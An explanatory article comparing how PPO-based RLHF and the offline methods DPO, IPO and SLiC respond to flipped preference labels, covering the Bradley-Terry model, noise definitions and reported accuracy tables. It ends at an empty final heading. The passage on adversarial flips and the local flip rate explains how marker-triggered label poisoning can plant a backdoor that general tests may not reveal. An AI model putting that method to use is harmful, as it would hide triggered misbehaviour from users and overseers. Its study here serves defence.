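# How PPO-based RLHF and the offline methods DPO, IPO and SLiC respond to wrong preference labels

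## Preference data and the four training methods

Preference tuning is a late stage in training a language model. Annotators, who may be people or other models, see a prompt with two responses and label the better one "chosen" and the other "rejected". The prompt and its two labelled responses form a preference pair, which is the unit of data. The developer then trains the model to produce more text like the chosen responses. Some labels are wrong because annotators misread, hurry or make other mistakes.

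Suppose a developer has 100 preference pairs, each a forum post with two summaries, and 20 of them are flipped, meaning that the summary labelled chosen is the worse one. The other 80 pairs are clean, so the flip rate, written ε, is 0.2. The developer doesn't know which pairs are flipped and can train on them in two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a separate network, the reward model, to score responses in line with the labels, then trains the language model on fresh responses that it generates and the reward model scores. This second step usually uses an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization (DPO), identity preference optimization (IPO) and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) instead train the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model, to make each chosen response more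 probable relative to the rejected one. For the 20 flipped pairs, this means making the worse summary more probable relative to the better one. Which approach produces the better language model, and does the answer change when 30 or 40 pairs are flipped?

### The Bradley-Terry model

Both RLHF and DPO rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives every response y to a prompt x a single number, its reward r(x, y), and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two rewards:

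P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 wins 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. The derivation of DPO later relies on this.

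Two of the model's assumptions matter for wrong labels. The first is that the responses to a prompt can be ranked in a single order from worst to best, so the model cannot represent annotators who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The second is that disagreement is normal. If A's score is 1.39 higher than B's, one in five honest annotators will still pick B, and the recorded label looks the same as one chosen by mistake.

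### RLHF in three steps

The standard recipe became widely known through InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human feedback (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Their annotators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which partly explains why other developers adopted the method.

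The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a pre-trained model to predict the next word in good examples of the task, such as well-written answers. A frozen copy of the result serves as the reference model in all later steps. The model that continues training is called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a distribution over responses to a prompt.

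The second step fits the reward model to the preference pairs. The network is often the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer on top that puts out a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe. Write h for the margin, the reward of the chosen response minus the reward of the rejected one. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of the label that the annotator gave is σ(h), and training makes the recorded labels as probable as possible by minimising

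loss = −log σ(h)

averaged over all pairs. A pair with h = 0 costs 0.69. At h = 2, where the reward model agrees firmly with the label, the cost is 0.13, and at h = −2, where it disagrees just as firmly, the cost is 2.13. This is logistic regression, the textbook method for sorting things into two classes, applied to the difference between two scores.

In the third step the policy learns to produce responses with high rewards without straying too far from the reference model. The objective to maximise is

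average over the policy's own responses of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same response. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another, and β sets its price. Suppose a response earns a reward of 1.5, the policy has become 148 times as likely as the reference model to write it, and β is 0.1. The logarithm of 148 is about 5, so the penalty is 0.5 and the response counts for 1.0. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is only accurate near the kind of text on which it was trained, and without some restraint the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

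Text comes in discrete words, so the developer cannot differentiate this objective directly and has to use reinforcement learning, usually PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues devised PPO for problems such as simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). In each iteration, the policy writes a new batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the scores. The algorithm then makes several rounds of small updates on that batch, which raise the probability of choices that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of the rest.

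What keeps the updates small is a cap. For each choice PPO multiplies an estimate of its advantage (how much better it turned out than expected) by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. As *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, the objective takes the smaller of two products, one with the ratio as it stands and one with the ratio clipped to lie between 1 − c and 1 + c. If c is 0.2, then a good choice earns no further credit after its probability has risen by 20%, and the push stops until the next batch. (Textbooks write ε for c, which has nothing to do with the flip rate.)

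This third step doesn't use the human labels. The 20 flipped pairs can affect the policy only through the reward model, which was trained on all 100 pairs and now scores responses that no annotator saw. If the reward model averages out the errors, they don't reach the policy, but if it learns them, PPO will train the policy to produce responses that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### How DPO turns the same objective into a loss on pairs

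RLHF with PPO takes a lot of memory and time. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SLiC-HF* that it adds a value network and a reward network, each of which may be as large as the policy, and that sampling inside the training loop slows every step. Rafailov and colleagues used algebra to remove both the reward network and the sampling.

Their starting point is that the objective of the third step has a known solution. For any reward function r, the best policy is

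π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divide by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response to the prompt. But the equation can be turned round to give the reward in terms of the policy:

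r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What is left of the reward is β times the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability, the implicit reward. The margin becomes

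h = β · log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

and putting this h into −log σ(h) gives the DPO loss. Training is then ordinary supervised learning on a fixed list of pairs.

The smaller β is, the more the two log-ratios must differ to produce a given margin. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1 requires them to differ by 10, so the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one must grow by a factor of about 22,000. For long responses, this takes only a small change in the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). If both responses are 100 tokens long, it is enough to make each token of the chosen response about 5% more probable and each token of the rejected response about 5% less probable.

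DPO works best when the reference model is the one that generated the responses. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the chosen responses alone and use the result as the reference model. If 20 of every 100 pairs are flipped, a fifth of the responses used in this fine-tuning are the worse of their pair, so the wrong labels affect the reference model too.

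The reward model in RLHF and the policy in DPO minimise the same function, −log σ(h), on the same pairs. RLHF computes the margin h from a network that outputs a single number, while DPO computes it from a language model's word-by-word probabilities. Pairs with equal margins therefore have equal weight in both methods. The loss alone cannot explain any difference in how RLHF and DPO respond to wrong labels, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that the two have the same optimum under ideal conditions.

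RLHF also produces two trained networks, a reward model and a language model, whereas DPO produces only a language model. This makes a common test, reward accuracy, easy to misread. Reward accuracy is the share of clean test pairs on which the right response gets the higher reward. For DPO, it is computed from the implicit reward, so it measures the language model itself. In the best-known comparisons of the two methods, the PPO figures come from the reward model before PPO training begins, so these comparisons are not between two finished language models.

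### Three offline losses in one notation

DPO, IPO and SLiC come from different papers with different motives, but the loss for each can be written as a function of the margin h just defined. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) show in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that each is a standard binary classification loss with the log-ratio difference in place of the classifier's prediction. Kong, Xu and colleagues use the three losses in the form below for experiments with flipped labels in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*. The last four columns give the loss at selected margins, and these values can be compared along a row but not down a column.

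| Method | Loss | Lowest point | h = 0 | h = 0.5 | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(h) | none; falls towards 0 as h grows | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| IPO | (h − 1/2)² | h = 1/2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 6.25 |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − h) | every h from 1 upwards | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

At the start of training the policy is normally a copy of the reference model, so every pair begins at h = 0. All three losses then raise the margin. With DPO, the upward force weakens as the margin grows but never reaches zero. With SLiC, the force is constant until the margin reaches 1 and then stops, a rule that comes from support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. IPO raises the margin to one half and lowers it if it overshoots. A flipped pair is treated the same way with its two responses swapped, so the shape of each loss also determines how much damage the pair can do.

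Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) proposed IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to avoid assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Both RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison, which have no upper limit. A response that always wins has infinite log-odds, so no finite β can keep the policy close to the reference model. IPO instead maximises the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. Its loss counts each pair twice, once in each order. With the chosen response first, the label is 1 and the squared error is (h − 1)². With the rejected response first, the label is 0 and the squared error is h². The average of the two is (h − 1/2)² plus a constant, which gives IPO its target of 1/2.

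Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy problem of two responses, where the first always wins and the reference model gives each a probability of one half. DPO drives the probability of the first response to 1 whatever the value of β. The IPO solution is σ(0.5/β), which is 0.62 when β is 1 and 0.99 when β is 0.1, so β still controls how far the model moves from the reference. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, so every response appears to always win or always lose. But a language model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts and cannot fit each pair separately, so the toy problem shows a tendency of the loss more than it predicts the result of training.

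Notation varies between papers, which can mislead readers. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues leave β out of h and put it into the target. Tang and colleagues keep β in h and set the IPO target at 1, while the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) and Kong and colleagues set it at one half. These losses are the same up to scale once β is adjusted for the target, so β = 0.2 with a target of 1 corresponds to β = 0.1 with a target of one half. In a controlled test and on a summarisation task, Tang and colleagues also found that the losses in this family reach similar trade-offs between performance and closeness to the reference model when β is tuned for each. An experiment that fixes one β for all three therefore partly measures how well that β suits each method.

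### The two versions of SLiC

The SLiC loss in the table is not the one that its inventors used on human feedback. The SLiC-HF loss of Zhao and colleagues is

max( 0, δ − log P(chosen) + log P(rejected) ) − λ · log P(target)

where P is the policy's plain probability for a text and δ is the required lead, which they set to 1. There is no reference model in the formula. The second term, weighted by λ, takes its place: it is a dose of ordinary fine-tuning on a target text, either a summary from the original fine-tuning data or the best-ranked of several samples. This keeps the policy near its starting point without a second copy of the model in memory.

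This change means that the two versions begin training with different sets of active pairs. In the reference-based version, every pair starts at h = 0 and is therefore active from the first step. In SLiC-HF, a pair's starting point depends on the fine-tuned model. If that model already assigns the chosen response at least e times (about 2.7 times) the probability of the rejected one, the pair contributes nothing to the first term. A longer response tends to start at a disadvantage, whatever its quality, because the probability of a text is a product over its words. A pair with a swapped label may therefore start out active in one version and inactive in the other.

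Experiments with bad labels draw on both lines of work on SLiC. Kong and colleagues write out the reference-based loss. *POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which corrupts preference data on purpose, lists SLiC-HF among its methods and credits it to Zhao and colleagues. A result for "SLiC" in one experiment may not apply to another if the formulas differ.

### Explicit reward models and on-policy sampling

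Researchers often describe PPO as online and DPO as offline. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses; Tang and colleagues define it as training on data that were not collected interactively with the model being trained. On-policy training uses responses that the model generates as it learns. "Online RLHF" usually means both that an explicit reward model is fitted to the labels and used to train the policy, and that the policy trains on its own fresh responses. PPO-based RLHF has both features and DPO has neither, so comparing the two does not show which feature caused a difference in results. Methods exist for all four combinations of these features.

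| | Fixed responses (offline) | Fresh responses from the policy (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| No explicit reward model | DPO, IPO, SLiC-HF on the human pairs | DPO or IPO on new pairs that people label as training goes on |
| Explicit reward or preference model | SLiC-HF on model-ranked samples | RLHF with PPO |

The lower left cell is the most useful for the question of wrong labels. Zhao and colleagues tested this combination in 2023. Besides training directly on the human pairs, they tried a variant they call sample-rank. They first trained a ranking model on the human preferences, then drew eight summaries per post from the fine-tuned model. The ranking model sorted these in a small tournament, and they trained the policy on the resulting winners and losers. They sampled only once, from a frozen model, so the training was offline. None of the pairs used to train the policy had human labels,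 so an annotator's mistake could do harm only if the ranking model had learned from it.

On ordinary human labels, with no flips added, the model trained directly on the human pairs beat the reference summaries 82.9% of the time, against 86.2% for the sample-rank variant. But the ranking model judged these comparisons, and it favours the variant it helped to train. When a pointwise reward model sorted the samples instead, the figure was 82.4%, no better than direct training. The two methods differed more clearly in stability. In direct training the summaries kept getting longer, whereas the sample-rank runs converged. Zhao and colleagues suspected that direct training was unstable because other models had written the responses in the human pairs. If so, part of the gain came from better-matched responses rather than from the ranking model itself.

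In controlled experiments, Zhang (2026), *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, found that an explicit preference model is a key factor in why iterative versions of DPO, which alternate between sampling and training, tend to do better than the offline original. The paper then proposes an offline method that first trains a preference model and then trains the policy on that model's estimated probabilities instead of the hard labels. For a flipped pair, the policy therefore trains on a probability rather than a label that treats the worse response as simply better. If the preference model has learned enough from the clean pairs, that probability may even favor the better response.

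## Kinds of bad label and how they are counted

How much a model can learn from the clean pairs depends on which pairs are flipped as well as how many. Suppose two datasets each have 4% of their labels wrong, but the errors are random in one and all on medical questions in the other. A model trained on the second dataset can learn to answer medical questions badly and everything else well. Researchers who add flips on purpose therefore need a rule for choosing pairs, and most use the simplest one, which is to choose them at random.

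### Random flips

Under random flips, every label has the same probability ε of being swapped, whatever the prompt and the responses. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, call this the standard assumption for learning from noisy data. Take a pair for which a fraction p of careful, honest annotators would prefer response A to response B. A label in favour of A can reach the dataset in two ways. Either the annotator preferred A and the label survived, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or the annotator preferred B and the label was swapped, which has probability ε(1 − p). The observed probability p' is the sum:

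p' = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

With p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, p' is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. Out of 100 labels for this pair, the 68 that favor A are 64 votes for A that were not swapped and 4 votes for B that were.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what flips do to the signal:

p' − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2)

A's lead over an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. In the example it falls from 30 points to 18, and at ε = 0.4 it would fall to 6. The better response wins most of the labels until ε reaches 0.5, where every pair's labels split evenly and no amount of data can show which response is better. If ε is above 0.5, the worse response wins most of the labels, but a developer who knew this could recover the signal by swapping every label.

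In the Bradley-Terry model the margin is the logarithm of the odds, so a reward model that matched the recorded labels exactly would give this pair a margin of 0.75 instead of 1.39. Flips also limit how large the fitted margin can be. If every annotator prefers A and one label in five is flipped, p' is 0.8 and the margin cannot exceed 1.39, however much better A is.

The formula gives p from the observed value only if the flip rate ε is known. An observed value of 0.68 fits p = 0.8 with a flip rate of 0.2, p = 0.95 with a flip rate of 0.3, or p = 0.68 with no flips. In the last case, people simply disagree about the pair.

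### Wrong labels and honest disagreement

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) discusses a prompt that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response goes through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. An annotator who wants help choosing may prefer the long response, while one who wants a quick reply may prefer the short one, and neither has made a mistake. If a third annotator prefers the short response but clicks the wrong button, the resulting label is an error, even though it is identical to the first annotator's label.

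Researchers count such cases differently. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) assume that an annotator first forms a preference, which follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that distraction or tampering, for example, may then swap the label. They count only the swap as a flip, and the formula for p' follows this definition. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) treat the rankings of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and call any label that disagrees with them noisy. A label that accurately records a minority preference therefore also counts as noise. For the pair with p = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, 20% of labels are wrong under the first definition and 32% under the second.

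This difference is large on real data. Gao and colleagues simulate one type of noise by drawing labels from the Bradley-Terry model after dividing the rewards by a temperature. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary model, with no mistakes added. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with summaries, a temperature of 0.9 produced 20% noise and 1.25 produced 25%, so annotators who behaved exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes would have a noise rate of a little over 20%. On Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, the rate would be nearly 30%.

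Zhang and colleagues studied how often annotators disagree, and why, in two datasets with several labels per pair. They left out cases where the annotators had only slight preferences. Annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and tagged the causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. Length was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an unclear prompt in 20% and 22%. Errors in a response, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, were a cause in 14% and 24%. Multiplying these last two shares by the disagreement rates gives a rough estimate that disagreements involving errors make up only 5 to 6% of all pairs. The estimate rests on small samples and excludes mistakes shared by all the annotators of a pair, since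 those produce no disagreement.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that when annotators disagree for valid reasons, the way a developer combines their labels determines which interpretations the model can learn. If the developer treats the minority's labels as noise, the model learns the majority's taste as if it were a fact about quality.

### Flips that depend on the pair

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. An annotator is more likely to pick the wrong response when the two are nearly equal, and the temperature method above reproduces this. Gao and colleagues also simulate a faulty reward model by adding a random error to each response's reward. A label flips when the errors outweigh the true gap between the two rewards, which happens mostly on close pairs. In their experiments, the type of noise made little difference at a given noise rate.

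Difficulty can also vary by prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a model in which each prompt has its own noise scale q:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( (r(A) − r(B)) / q )

A large q, which may come from an unclear task, moves the probability towards one half. Binary labels depend only on the ratio of the quality difference to q, so a small difference in quality on a clear prompt looks the same as a large difference on a confusing one. Khorasani and colleagues checked whether annotators who report a strong preference are more reliable. On HelpSteer3, a held-out annotator agreed 3.65 percentage points more often on strongly preferred pairs. This effect is small, so stated strength is a weak guide to which labels are wrong.

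Xu and colleagues give every pair its own flip rate, which replaces the single ε in the formula for p'. A logistic model predicts this rate from the responses' lengths, perplexity (how improbable a language model finds the text) and implicit rewards. To create flipped data, they randomly initialize such a model, adjust it to reach the total flip rate they want, and swap every pair whose predicted flip probability is at least 0.8. Once the model is set, a pair's features fully determine whether it is flipped, so a 20% flip rate in these experiments does not mean that a random 20% of pairs are flipped.

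Some errors follow the annotator's habits. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes each annotator by a table that gives the probability of each recorded label for each true preference. An annotator who avoids taking sides, for example, has a high probability of recording a tie when one response is better. The method assumes that each comparison has one true preference, so it cannot represent real differences in preference, such as those between the two necklace buyers. AI judges can also be biased by the position of a response, its length and whether it comes from a model in the judge's own family. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists these biases and treats each as an error on an identifiable group of pairs.

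Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, turn such biases into a formula. With a single bias it is

p' = (1 − w)p + w·b

where w is the share of labels that follow the bias and b is the probability that the bias alone would favour A. Random flips are the special case b = 1 − p. If b is one half, the annotator is guessing, and since half of all guesses are right by luck, 20% guesses amount to a flip rate of only 10%.

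For other biases, w isn't a flip rate either. Suppose 30% of labels go to the longer response regardless of quality, and the better response is the longer one in half the pairs. Then 15% of all labels are wrong (ignoring honest disagreement), all of them on pairs where the better response is shorter, and the error rate on those pairs is 30%. In one experiment, Afzali and colleagues added two kinds of biased data, each equal to 10% of their clean set and counted as 10% noise. They swapped the labels on the harmfulness pairs. For the length bias, they added pairs whose preferred response was much longer and kept the original labels, which may have been correct.

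An adversary can pick the pairs that do the most damage, limited only by how many labels they can change. The flip rate measures how many labels were changed, but not which ones. In one version of the attack, the adversary puts a marker, such as an odd word or symbol, in some of the prompts and flips the labels only on those, so that the trained model misbehaves when the marker appears and looks normal otherwise. Afzali and colleagues use the same mechanism defensively, to teach a model what each bias looks like.

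### The local flip rate

The overall flip rate is an average over all pairs, so it can be low even when nearly every label in one group of pairs is wrong. The local flip rate is the flip rate within a single group. For example, if 400 of 10,000 pairs have a marker in the prompt and only those 400 labels are flipped, the overall rate is 4%, but the local rate is 100% for pairs with the marker and zero for the rest.

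If the same 400 flips fell at random, the observed probability for a pair with p = 0.8 would drop only to 0.776. With the flips concentrated on prompts that contain the marker, it drops to 0.2 for those prompts and stays at 0.8 for the rest. The 50% limit therefore applies separately to each kind of prompt the model can distinguish, and a dataset with few errors overall can be far above the limit for one kind. A general test may not show this, because getting every marked pair wrong lowers reward accuracy by at most four points on clean test pairs with the same mix of prompts.

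### How noisy ordinary labels are

Researchers often say that 20 to 40% of preference labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues collected figures from earlier work that support this range. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions, the figures were 19 to 37% for crowd workers and 15 to 34% for AI judges. For reward models on TL;DR, they were 21 to 27%. Most such figures are rates of disagreement with another labeller, whom the researchers assume to be right.

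In the first version of their paper, Liang and colleagues concluded that 25 to 45% of preference labels are noise. They had measured agreement between labellers on TL;DR pairs, 200 labelled by people and 1,000 by language models, and found rates between 57% and 76%. Their noise figure is roughly 100% minus the agreement rate, which is correct only if one of the two labellers is always right.

If both make mistakes, some of the disagreements are the other labeller's fault. Suppose each is wrong with probability e, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

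agreement = (1 − e)² + e²

An agreement of 76% then gives an error rate of 14%, and 57% gives 31%. The same equation also describes people who make no mistakes but whose opinions are split 86 to 14 or 69 to 31. Errors could also be more common than this, since two labellers who share a bias towards long answers will agree when they are both wrong. So the agreement figures show that labels are inconsistent, but they don't establish a flip rate of 25 to 45%.

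Newer measurements also can't separate errors from differences of opinion. For *PADMÉ* (2026), three people labelled 150 pairs and were unanimous on 77, so any two of them agreed 68% of the time on average. By the equation above, either each person had a 20% error rate, or there were no errors and opinions were split 80 to 20. A single rate may not fit all three annotators, though, because Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranged from 0.12 to 0.63 between annotators. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose the same label 39% of the time, compared with 6% expected from random guessing. They had four options, so the figure isn't comparable with those for two-way choices.

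AI judges have become much more capable since Gao and colleagues collected their figures, but they don't clearly agree with human voters more often. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, the older judges disagreed with people 22 to 36% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro disagreed with human choices about 38% of the time over 10,000 votes. This doesn't show that judges have become worse, because the way ties are counted can change such figures by many percentage points. Voters may also differ so much among themselves that no judge could agree with them much more often.

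### Injected flips and the labels already there

An experimenter who flips 20% of the labels in a real dataset adds those flips to whatever errors it already contains. If a share a of the labels was wrong to begin with, the share wrong afterwards is

a(1 − ε) + ε(1 − a)

The first term is smaller than a because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. The second term counts the correct labels that the experimenter makes wrong. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at the start, injected rates of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40% produce true rates of 25, 30, 35, 40 and 45%. A graph that appears to cover noise rates from 0 to 40% would then cover 25 to 45%, half the apparent range.

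Liang and colleagues suspected that TL;DR is already noisy, because the model trained with their noise-tolerant method had a win rate 9.1 points higher than the DPO model even without injected flips. This is weak evidence, since a new loss can do better for reasons other than noise, but the agreement figures for TL;DR make the conclusion plausible.

A 0% flip rate also means different things in different papers. On the UltraFeedback dataset, Xu and colleagues removed pairs with nearly equal scores before injecting flips, which left 42,400 of 61,100 training pairs. For the 0% condition they kept all 61,100. Going from 0% to 10% therefore changes the dataset as well as the flip rate, and some of the pairs most likely to have had bad labels are present only at 0%. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by discarding the human labels and using their reward model to label fresh pairs. Their 0%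 labels are clean when measured against that model, but the model was trained on human labels.

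## Measured performance as more labels are flipped

In 2024 Kong and colleagues measured how PPO, DPO, IPO and SLiC perform with 10 to 40% of the training labels flipped. These results were a baseline for PerpCorrect, their method for finding and correcting flipped pairs. They reported the PPO results separately from most of the offline results and didn't compare the two groups. Accuracy drops by 10 points for PPO and by 36 to 39 points for the offline methods. The PPO figures don't describe a language model that PPO trained, so the difference isn't strong evidence that PPO copes better with wrong labels.

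### Reward accuracy from 10% to 40% flips

Kong and colleagues started with Meta's open model Llama-2-7B and fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of instructions with answers. Their preference data came from Golden HH, a variant of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They kept only the single-turn conversations, which left 12,066 pairs for training and 654 for testing. They then flipped each training label with a fixed probability (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4) and trained the model on the resulting data with each method. To fit each run on one graphics card, they used QLoRA, which compresses the model's weights and trains only a small number of added ones.

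The table gives the mean reward accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Method | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% | Fall from 10% to 40% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 92.53 ± 0.81 | 82.62 ± 0.40 | 68.50 ± 2.52 | 53.15 ± 2.60 | 39.4 |
| SLiC | 96.70 ± 1.91 | 87.75 ± 1.33 | 76.17 ± 6.77 | 58.59 ± 8.02 | 38.1 |
| IPO | 98.07 ± 0.84 | 92.73 ± 0.63 | 79.17 ± 3.48 | 61.64 ± 0.32 | 36.4 |
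| PPO (reward model only) | 96.64 ± 0.15 | 92.71 ± 1.30 | 90.21 ± 4.05 | 86.29 ± 0.77 | 10.4 |

PPO doesn't lead at every flip rate. With 10% of labels flipped, IPO is 1.4 points ahead of PPO, and SLiC is level with PPO. With 20% flipped, IPO and PPO are equal. Between 20% and 30%, IPO loses 13.6 points and PPO loses 2.5. At 40%, PPO leads IPO by 25 points and DPO by 33. Even taken at face value, these figures are no reason for a developer with 20% wrong labels to choose PPO over IPO.

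On clean test pairs, DPO's error rate rises much faster than the reward model's as more training labels are flipped. At flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, DPO ranks 7.5%, 17.4%, 31.5% and 46.9% of the test pairs wrongly, which is fairly close to the flip rate each time. The reward model ranks 3.4%, 7.3%, 9.8% and 13.7% wrongly, about a third of the flip rate.

Among the offline methods, IPO has the highest accuracy at every flip rate and DPO the lowest. The lead of IPO over DPO at 40% is 8.5 points, several times the standard deviation of either. SLiC varies too much between runs for a firm ranking at high flip rates, since its standard deviation reaches 8 points and its lead over DPO at 40% is only 5.4. (For DPO at 30% and 40%, Kong and colleagues also print a second pair of standard deviations, 1.28 and 0.98. These match their values for a different model exactly, so they are probably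 a copying error.)

### What the reward accuracy figures measure

For PPO, Kong and colleagues define reward accuracy as how often the reward model gives the chosen response in a test pair the higher score, so it doesn't depend on the language model that PPO then trains. The row shows that a reward model can rank most pairs correctly after training on 40% flipped labels, but not what kind of text a policy trained with that reward model would write.

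The offline metric is less clearly defined. Kong and colleagues describe it as "the winning rate of policy generations against the selected preferences" on the test set. Read literally, this means the trained model writes new responses and a judge compares them with the chosen ones. They credit the metric to Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), who use two measures in *Provably Robust DPO*. One is "evaluation accuracy", the reward accuracy based on the implicit reward. The other is a win rate, in which another language model compares the policy's new responses with the chosen ones.

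Kong and colleagues describe their metric in words that resemble a definition of win rate, but their results look like evaluation accuracy. They name no judge, and they call the metric reward accuracy. The offline methods' scores also approach 50% as the flip rate approaches one half. Accuracy on pairs must do this, because a model that has learned nothing about which response is better is right half the time. A win rate could approach any value, depending on how good the starting model and the comparison responses are.

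The exact figures support this reading. To the two decimals printed, all four PPO results in the table are whole multiples of 1/1,962, and all twelve offline results are whole multiples of 1/1,968. Since 1,962 is 3 × 654, the PPO results are probably averages of three runs on the 654 test pairs. The offline denominator is 3 × 656, which could come from averaging the results of batches of four. The last batch would have only two pairs, and each would count double, as if there were 656 pairs in total. TRL, the training library that Kong and colleagues adapted, averages reward accuracy over batches in this way. Counting a judge's verdicts on 654 responses would more naturally produce multiples of 1/654.

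So the table very probably compares how a reward model and three finished policies rank existing responses, and no row involves newly written text. A fair comparison of the four policies would compute the PPO policy's implicit reward too, or have a judge evaluate new responses from all four.

Whether this matters depends on how closely reward accuracy follows the quality of a model's writing. Chowdhury and colleagues report a strong correlation between evaluation accuracy and the average reward of generated text in their experiments. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests a variant of DPO that also uses labels for which of two preferences is stronger. But as the researchers added label noise, one version's accuracy on test pairs rose slightly while its win rate declined. They suggest that the noise kept the model from overfitting to weak preferences.

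The reward model's accuracy on test pairs can also be misleading for PPO. If the model overrates a kind of response that is rare in those pairs, its accuracy will barely change, but the policy may learn to write that kind of response all the time.

### Other limits of the comparison

Kong and colleagues give no results without injected flips. With 10% of labels flipped, DPO is already 5.5 points behind IPO, but it is unclear how much of this gap the flips caused. Even with no injected flips, DPO might do worse than IPO on this dataset with these settings.

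Every method also used the same settings, with a learning rate of 0.0003, a β of 0.1 and batches of 20 pairs. Tang and colleagues' work on β suggests that a shared setting can suit one loss better than another. It may also suit a reward model better than a policy, because the reward model has to learn only a single score. Kong and colleagues left the remaining settings at the library's defaults and don't state how many passes each method made through the data. The number of passes can matter a great deal when labels are wrong.

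Golden HH is an unusually easy dataset. Xu and colleagues, who also use it, note that its chosen and rejected responses come from distinct distributions. A model may therefore tell them apart by style, without judging how helpful or harmless they are. This would help explain how IPO reached 98% accuracy with a tenth of its training labels wrong.

Kong and colleagues tested DPO, but not PPO, on harder data. They trained phi-2, a smaller Microsoft model, on Golden HH and on OASST1, a set of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated.

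| DPO with phi-2 | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% | Fall from 10% to 40% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden HH | 93.19 | 85.57 | 73.07 | 54.98 | 38.2 |
| OASST1 | 66.94 | 62.61 | 58.44 | 52.42 | 14.5 |

On OASST1, the model's accuracy started only 16.9 points above the 50% expected from guessing. It fell by 14.5 points, which left a lead of 2.4 points and removed 86% of the original lead. On Golden HH, the same model lost 88% of its lead, so by this measure DPO was about equally fragile on both datasets.

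The PPO reward model lost only 22% of its lead over guessing, but Kong and colleagues measured this with one model on one easy dataset. On OASST1, a reward model might also start near 67% accuracy, only 17 points above guessing, so a fall of 10 points would remove more than half of its lead.

### A comparison of finished models

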